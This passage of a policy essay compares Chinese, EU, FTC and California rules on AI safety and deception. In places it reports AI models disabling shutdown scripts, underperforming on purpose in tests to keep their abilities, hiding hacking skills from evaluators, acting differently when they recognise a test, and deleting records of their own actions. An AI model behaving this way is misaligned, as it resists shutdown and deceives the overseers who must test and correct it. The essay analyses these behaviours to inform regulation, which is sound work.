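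The operator must also be able to stop the agent. Version 2.0 includes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The agent should not have access to this control, since some models have reportedly disabled scripts meant to shut them down. Engineers would also need a tested way to run the grid by hand once the agent is stopped.

These measures protect against accidents and against outsiders who hijack an agent. They do little to stop an owner who wants to cause harm, because that owner will approve the agent's harmful actions. The provider then has to refuse the request, notice the pattern of use or close the account. It can do none of these when someone runs an open model on a private computer, so what the model learned in training matters more.

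TC260 divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a move from a fixed list of risks to managing a system throughout its life. According to state media's summary on CCTV News, companies are similarly expected under version 3.0 to build safety into design, development, launch, operation and retirement.

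### How much of this is compulsory?

Very little of the advice on agents is compulsory so far:

| Text | What it asks | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Grade risks and apply matching safeguards | No |
| Agent policy of May 2026 | Keep agents controllable and leave final decisions to users | Not by itself |
| National standard for agent safety | Safety requirements, still being drafted | Yes, once it is in force as a mandatory standard |
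| TC260's 2025 emergency guidance | Report serious incidents involving generative AI | No |
| The 2023 Measures | Stop, remove and report illegal content | Yes |

The agent policy of 8 May 2026 warns of "operational loss of control" and asks developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. It also says users should keep the final say and know which decisions an agent makes by itself. The Standard calls these provisions rules, but a law-firm article on Mondaq describes the text as a policy document. The policy's title includes the term "implementation opinions" (实施意见), a type of document that Chinese authorities use to direct policy.

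The policy would regulate industries according to their risk. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves. *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), an English translation on a security blog, says only that the government will "support the development of" mandatory standards in high-risk fields. If that translation is right, the standards are only planned and do not yet bind hospitals.

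City News Service also reports a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027 and a list of 19 uses that the government wants to encourage. These plans give the authorities a reason to write standards quickly, because so many companies will be using agents, and a reason to keep the standards light.

It's unclear how users could have the final say when an agent acts faster than a person can. An engineer, for example, cannot approve every split-second adjustment to a power grid. The user could set limits in advance and approve only actions outside them, but the agent would then make most decisions alone. A strict reading of "final decision" would rule out this arrangement and make many agents useless.

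The mandatory standard could settle such questions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a national standard on agent security frameworks is in preparation, and this may be the same project. Concordia expects the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to speed up this work. TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for its AI safety standards in 2026. The committee's report on agents, which Concordia AI summarises, proposes eight new standards, six of them within one or two years. The proposals include standards for testing agents and for several agents working together.

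Companies already have some binding duties to report incidents. Article 14 of the 2023 Measures requires them to report illegal content. The CAC's general measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious ones within hours. If the grid agent caused a large blackout or leaked customers' data, its operator would probably have to report it under those measures.

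Neither of these duties clearly applies when a model deliberately fails a safety test in a laboratory, because the model has not damaged a network or shown the public illegal content. Its developer could keep the result private, even though other developers might want to check their own models for the same behaviour.

### Is there a point at which development must stop?

None of the binding texts appears to name a capability or behaviour that would require a company to stop developing a model. The 2023 Measures exempt models that the public cannot use, so a developer could find that its unreleased model helps people make weapons, or resists being switched off, and still keep training it without breaching the Measures.

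The Framework has not filled this gap. Its principles include research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests TC260 regards those norms as unfinished. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 stop a system that is already running, and the red lines for open models concern how people use those models.

Even without such a threshold, the authorities can delay a product. The Standard reports that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC completed its rules. Officials could also delay a dangerous model by refusing its filing, but only if the company wants to offer a public service in China and officials learn of the danger.

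A fixed threshold would also have drawbacks, because testers disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities and a developer might avoid tests that could force it to stop. Requiring developers to test and report would reduce this avoidance, and the authorities would at least know that a decision was needed.

### Voluntary red lines

Some Chinese researchers have proposed stopping points. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is separate from TC260's similarly named Framework and has no legal force.

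The Framework sets two kinds of threshold: yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark risks it classes as intolerable. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring, while one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The areas of concern include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and models that deceive people or copy themselves.

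The laboratory tested a range of models in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in it for deception or self-copying. Those models are now old. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of advanced models that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

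The voluntary framework goes further than TC260's because it sets out in advance what should happen when a model becomes too dangerous. But a developer that adopts it still judges its own models, and can abandon it when a rival is about to release something better. The framework also depends on tests that a model may recognise and try to manipulate.

### Do companies keep their promises?

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments. They promised to test their models for serious dangers, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to have staff responsible for safety. These are mostly promises to make an effort, and none is as definite as a red line.

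Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had made a more demanding pledge at an international summit in Seoul that May. It agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is some evidence that such concerns affect decisions. The company delayed publishing the model's parameters because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also offered to scan open-source software for flaws, which gives defenders a head start. But Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model after publication. The delay helps only if defenders fix enough software before attackers get the model.

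The results of safety tests are less encouraging. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. Concordia AI reports that CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry that helps organise the companies' commitments, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT has little reason to make Chinese companies look bad, which makes its finding somewhat more credible. Concordia's monitoring for early 2026 found better safeguards against misuse but little progress on loss of control.

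A company whose models get poor results may still have kept a promise to test them, since it may have found the problems and released the models anyway. Outsiders would need the company's records to know. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that regular professional testing of safeguards was still lacking. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could supply some of the missing evidence.

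Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and give it little priority as a research subject. If so, voluntary promises will probably change less than a binding standard would. Several people the researchers met blamed American chip export limits, which leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. The shortage may be real, but companies still choose how to divide their computing power between testing a model and training the next one.

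## How do these rules differ from European and American rules on AI deception?

The main European and American rules on deception depend on whether a company or its AI system misleads people, while the ban on false and harmful information in the 2023 Measures depends on what an output contains. A misleading sales pitch that contains only true statements can therefore break the Western rules without breaking that ban. An unintended error about a drug dose can break the ban, but it usually isn't deception under the Western rules. Other laws make this difference less clear, because Europe and America also have rules on inaccurate output and China also has rules on manipulation.

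### The European ban on deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans certain systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company or other organisation markets the system, puts it into service or uses it.
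2. The system uses one of the three kinds of technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect. It must noticeably weaken their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A deceptive technique can involve misleading information as well as false information. The Commission suggests using EU consumer law as a guide to what counts as distorting a decision. Under that law, even accurate information can be misleading because of how a trader presents it.

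The ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to change people's behaviour. The initial proposal covered only systems intended to do so, and later amendments added systems that have that effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission adds that a system may learn deceptive techniques without anyone intending it, because they improve its performance. For example, a lender's chatbot might learn that more people sign if it falsely tells them an offer ends tonight. If a borrower takes on a ruinous loan because of that claim, the ban could apply even though nobody at the company wrote it.

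The EU AI Act gives providers some protection. *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, says it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the cause lies outside the system and the provider could not reasonably foresee or control it.

Hallucinations usually fall outside the EU's ban on deceptive AI techniques. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system that incidentally presents false information is probably not using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But this exclusion is meant for systems that aren't intended or deployed for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections, so a medical chatbot that invents doses can't count on it.

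Breaches of the ban carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as a reason to interpret the ban narrowly. The top fine under China's companion rules is only 200,000 yuan.

### What does the FTC have to show?

In the United States, the most general rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. As summarised by the FTC (2016), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide.

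This test is easier to meet than the European one because the FTC does not have to prove purpose or significant harm. Free Press (2026), an American media advocacy group, notes that the FTC also does not have to show that a particular consumer believed the claim. If a shop's chatbot falsely tells customers that only three kettles are left, the FTC could act without finding anyone who hurried to buy one.

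The FTC's deception test also covers many kinds of conduct. The agency's examples of deceptive practices include misleading price claims, bait-and-switch selling and failing to perform a promised service, so an official can look at the whole sale and not just at one sentence. But the test protects consumers, and an engineer who tests a model for its developer is not buying anything, so the test mostly doesn't cover a model that fools the engineer.

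Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them.

### California's duty to report a deceptive model

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the only one of these three laws whose wording covers a model that deceives its own developer. It applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the most advanced models.

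SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

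Unlike the other three kinds of incident, this one does not require actual harm. The developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

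A developer breaks this part of SB 53 if it fails to report that a model deceived it. The law does not make the deception itself illegal or require the developer to switch the model off.

The exception for evaluations excludes many of the best-known examples of AI deception. Apollo Research's tests, in which models did badly at arithmetic to keep their abilities, were designed to see whether models would do this, so developers would not have to report the results. The exception probably encourages such research, since a company might run fewer tests if it had to report every time it provoked bad behaviour. But the exception may not apply if a model secretly underperforms on a test of hacking skills, because that test is designed to measure hacking and not to elicit deception. It is harder to say whether underperforming subverts the developer's "controls or monitoring", though it arguably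 does if the developer uses the score to decide which safeguards the model needs.

The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would probably break this rule if it announced that its model could not hack, even though it knew the model had cheated on the test.

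### Which rules require purpose?

It would be wrong to describe the difference as Chinese rules about content against Western rules about intention. Most of the Western tests don't require intention either:

| Rule | Must a statement be false? | Is purpose needed? | What result is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Measures, ban on false and harmful information | Yes | No | Harm, though the text doesn't specify how much |
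| 2026 companion rules, manipulation clause | No | Not mentioned | An unreasonable decision and damage to the user's rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | No, effect is enough | A distorted decision and significant harm, at least as a likely result |
| FTC deception test | No | No | Consumers are likely to be misled on something that matters to their decision |
| SB 53, deceptive model | No | Apparently yes, on the model's part | A materially higher catastrophic risk |

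The main difference is whether an official has to show an actual or likely effect on someone. The ban in the 2023 Measures applies to an output as soon as the system generates it, even if nobody believes it. The EU and FTC tests require at least a likely effect on a person's decision, as does the Chinese manipulation clause.

### Four cases under each set of rules

The differences are easier to see in particular cases:

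| Case | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot mistakenly recommends twice the safe dose of a child's medicine | Probably breaches the ban on false and harmful information | Probably not a deceptive technique, but liability law may apply | Not deception, unless the company exaggerated the chatbot's reliability |
| A chatbot makes a true statement on a banned subject | Can breach Article 4(1) | No deception | No deception |
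| A shop's chatbot reports a thousand kettle sales but not that most buyers returned them | Outside the ban on false information, but advertising law may apply | Consumer law applies; the AI Act does only if the harm is significant | Deceptive if the omission is material |
| A model hides its hacking ability in a safety test | No binding rule clearly applies | May breach the AI Act after release | May require a report in California |

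A Chinese official could check the wrong dose against the leaflet in the medicine box and would not need to find out why the chatbot made the mistake. The European exclusion for hallucinations is harder to apply here because the question is about health, but the provider may have offered the chatbot for general use, with a warning to consult a doctor. TC260's test standard is hard to apply to general chatbots that answer medical questions for the same reason.

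A European family might have a better chance of compensation. The EU's new directive on defective products covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and it does not require proof that the company was careless, whereas the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service and required proof of fault. But the directive does not count mere information as a product, so the company could argue that the wrong dose is bad information rather than a software defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar distinction under the previous directive, when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

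The rules differ most on true statements about banned subjects. A chatbot that correctly reports Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Peace Prize deceives nobody, so the Western tests for deception don't cover it. Under Article 4(1), accuracy would not protect the provider if officials decided that the answer harmed the nation's image. European law also restricts some true statements, such as publishing a private person's medical records, but to protect that person's privacy.

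In the kettle case, the omission misleads the consumer. The FTC's test directly covers omissions, as does Europe's directive on unfair commercial practices. The AI Act's ban would not apply to a loss as small as the price of a kettle, though it might apply if a chatbot sold risky investments to pensioners in the same way. China could also act without relying on the 2023 Measures. Its Advertising Law treats an advertisement as false if misleading content deceives or misleads consumers, so a regulator could pursue the shop if the chatbot's message counts as advertising.

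A model that hides its ability is the hardest case for each set of rules. Version 3.0 of the Framework describes this conduct in clause 2.1.1(d), but only as guidance. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example of a system that recognises an evaluation, stops its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards, which "may be prohibited" if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. To prove a breach, an official could argue that the deception led the testers to approve a release they would otherwise have stopped, and that the released system is likely to harm other people. This reading fits the words of the ban, which covers harm to "another person", but it stretches a rule written mainly to protect people's own choices. The ban also doesn't cover anything that happens before someone markets the system or puts it to use.

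### Western duties of accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their working life. The provider must state this level in the instructions. Like Article 4(5) of the 2023 Measures, Article 15 sets no figure and applies regardless of intent. It mainly concerns how well a system performs its task, which for a recruitment system might mean how often it ranks applicants correctly. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because it answers questions.

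The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer to requiring truth. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warnings about ChatGPT's unreliability were useful but not enough to satisfy this principle. The Hangzhou court gave such warnings more weight, although its case concerned a university campus, not a person.

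The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two GDPR complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would also have blocked true ones. The Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang suspects that Baidu blocked his name in the same way. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which would make it more believable to someone who knew him.

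People can also sue for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement, when the lawsuit did not mention him. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, after seeing the chatbot's warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. It also found no negligence or damages, and held that Walters, as a public figure, had not shown that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

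Li won in Nanjing on facts that seemed similar. The outcomes differed partly because American protection of speech makes it hard for public figures to win. But the facts also differed. Baidu displayed its answer with search results that anyone might look up, whereas the only person known to have read the false claim about Walters did not believe it. European courts may also be more willing to help claimants. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against Elon Musk's company xAI, after its chatbot Grok made a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact.

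These laws depend on content being false, as the Chinese ban does, but each covers only certain subjects. The GDPR covers information about identifiable people, and defamation law protects a particular person or organisation. Neither would cover a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong, or one that accurately criticises a government.

### An American draft on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some inaccurate AI output as deception. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains how the agency might use Section 5 of the FTC Act, and would not be a new law.

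According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another aim, such as an ideology, breaks that promise. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices". A clear and lasting disclosure could avoid liability, but a line buried in the terms of service might not.

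The FTC's draft policy statement excludes hallucinations that result from technical limits, though a company could still be liable for misstating how often they happen. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the draft's target as intentional steering, including steering to comply with state AI laws. The FTC would therefore look for deliberate conduct in these cases, even though its ordinary test does not require it.

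Chinese content rules could create this kind of case. When asked about Taiwan's independence movement, DeepSeek-R1 gave the official Chinese position as fact, which may be the safe answer under Chinese rules. If a company marketed such a model to Americans as accurate and did not disclose this, the marketing would probably be deceptive under the draft's reasoning. Arnold & Porter report that complying with a state's law would be no defence, and complying with Chinese law would presumably not be one either.

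The proposal has met strong opposition. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the FTC must find that a promise was made rather than assume it. The 1983 statement requires outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand an implied claim when its meaning isn't obvious. The State Attorneys General (2026) object that models are not naturally unbiased, and that removing unlawful bias improves them. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the draft is wrong about how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

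These objections are weaker against a company that advertises its model as neutral while secretly training it to favour one party, because that would be a fairly ordinary false claim about a product. They are stronger if the FTC assumes that every chatbot comes with an implied promise of neutrality and then decides what a neutral answer would be. The FTC had not adopted the draft by early September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*.

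### Should chatbots have a legal duty to tell the truth?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, have proposed a broader duty than any of these. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) describes a harm they call "careless speech", in which a chatbot gives confident, plausible answers that contain small errors, misleading references or one-sided information. Each answer may do little damage, but they argue that together such answers could gradually degrade what a society knows, with particular risks for science and education.

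If a chatbot teaches a million pupils a slightly wrong version of a treaty, they have no good claim under the laws described so far, because none of them has lost money, the error defames nobody, and the provider did not intend to mislead them. The three researchers found that EU law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, which apply to particular sectors. They want providers of both general and specialised language models to have a legal duty to reduce careless speech. They model this duty on those of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a German case in which Google was liable for defamatory search suggestions.

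A European duty to produce only true statements would face the same objections as the "true and accurate" clause that the CAC dropped in 2023. But Wachter and her colleagues ask providers to mitigate careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth, which could work as a duty to make an effort. Such a duty would resemble Article 4(5), and it would need a way to measure success to achieve more than that article has.

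Another objection is that someone would have to decide what is true, which is harder for the causes of a war than for a boiling point. The proposal would use open, democratic processes rather than leave the decision to a company or a ministry. That is better than a secret list of questions, but majorities are sometimes wrong, and a public process could take months to settle a question that a chatbot answers in seconds. A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. It could require providers to check that their references exist and support the answer, and to show uncertainty where good sources disagree.

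A duty of truth might also make chatbots refuse more questions, so a regulator would have to count unnecessary refusals against the provider, as TC260's standard does for a limited set of questions.

### Which approach is easier to prove?

Content duties are usually easier to enforce when the facts are clear, as with the invented baby milk recall. Applying the EU's ban to the same recall would require proof of a technique, a distorted decision and a causal link between them, and the company holds much of that evidence.

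This advantage disappears when the facts are disputed or the harm is uncertain. Providers may also block whole subjects to avoid a rare wrong answer. A rule on conduct focuses on a pattern, such as a chatbot inventing a deadline whenever a customer hesitates.

Proving deliberate steering is harder still. PYMNTS points out that AI systems give different answers to the same question even without steering, and that the FTC has no test to separate an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Outputs alone may never show whether steering was deliberate, but developers leave other evidence, including instructions to annotators, training examples and internal messages. For example, a company's instructions to reward answers that praised its own products would be direct evidence of its purpose.

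### Who decides what is true?

The best argument against broad content duties is that they let the authorities decide which statements are false and which of those are harmful, even statements about the authorities themselves. A rule against misleading people gives officials less power over which subjects can be discussed, because they must link a statement to its effect on someone.

The dispute over the FTC's draft shows that this protection is incomplete. To find that a company distorted an answer, an official needs some idea of what the undistorted answer would be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, argues that the draft would make the FTC "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate" and so violate the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech. It also fears that vague terms would let officials put informal pressure on developers.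 The International Center for Law & Economics wants the FTC to explain how it would stay within constitutional limits. Arnold & Porter expect the agency to reply that it is only policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

The danger of either kind of rule depends heavily on the courts and defences that limit it. Defamation law restricts false content, but in most Western countries truth is a defence, the injured person normally has to bring the case, and an independent court decides it. The prohibitions in Article 4(1) mostly lack these safeguards. A duty to state drug doses accurately, enforced by courts and open to expert evidence, would threaten free expression far less than a ban on whatever officials consider harmful to the nation's image.

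### Systems with disputed intentions

Content duties have a clear advantage with AI because regulators can apply them to a language model's output without deciding whether the model can intend anything. Researchers disagree on that question.

The EU reaches a similar result by accepting proof of effect in place of proof of purpose. The Commission also writes that a system may pursue "implicit objectives" of its own, but officials don't have to prove those objectives if they can show the system's effect on people. The FTC's ordinary test doesn't require proof of purpose either, since it depends on what consumers would probably understand.

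SB 53 is less well protected, because the words "deceptive techniques" and "to subvert" suggest that the model must be trying to get around its developer's controls. A developer that did not want to report an incident could argue that its model had only made a mistake. The text also allows the state to answer that "to subvert" describes what the technique does, not a state of mind, and that a model that deletes the record of its own actions has subverted the monitoring, regardless of what happened inside the model.

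A hidden ability is even harder to detect, because the only sign may be a low score, with no deleted record to find. Testers can get better evidence by training the model briefly on the task. If a few examples raise its hacking score from very poor to expert, the model probably had most of the skill already. A law could require developers to report a large jump in score like this without first deciding whether the model had deceived them. The law would then also cover a model that had misunderstood the test, and the developer could investigate the cause after reporting the jump.
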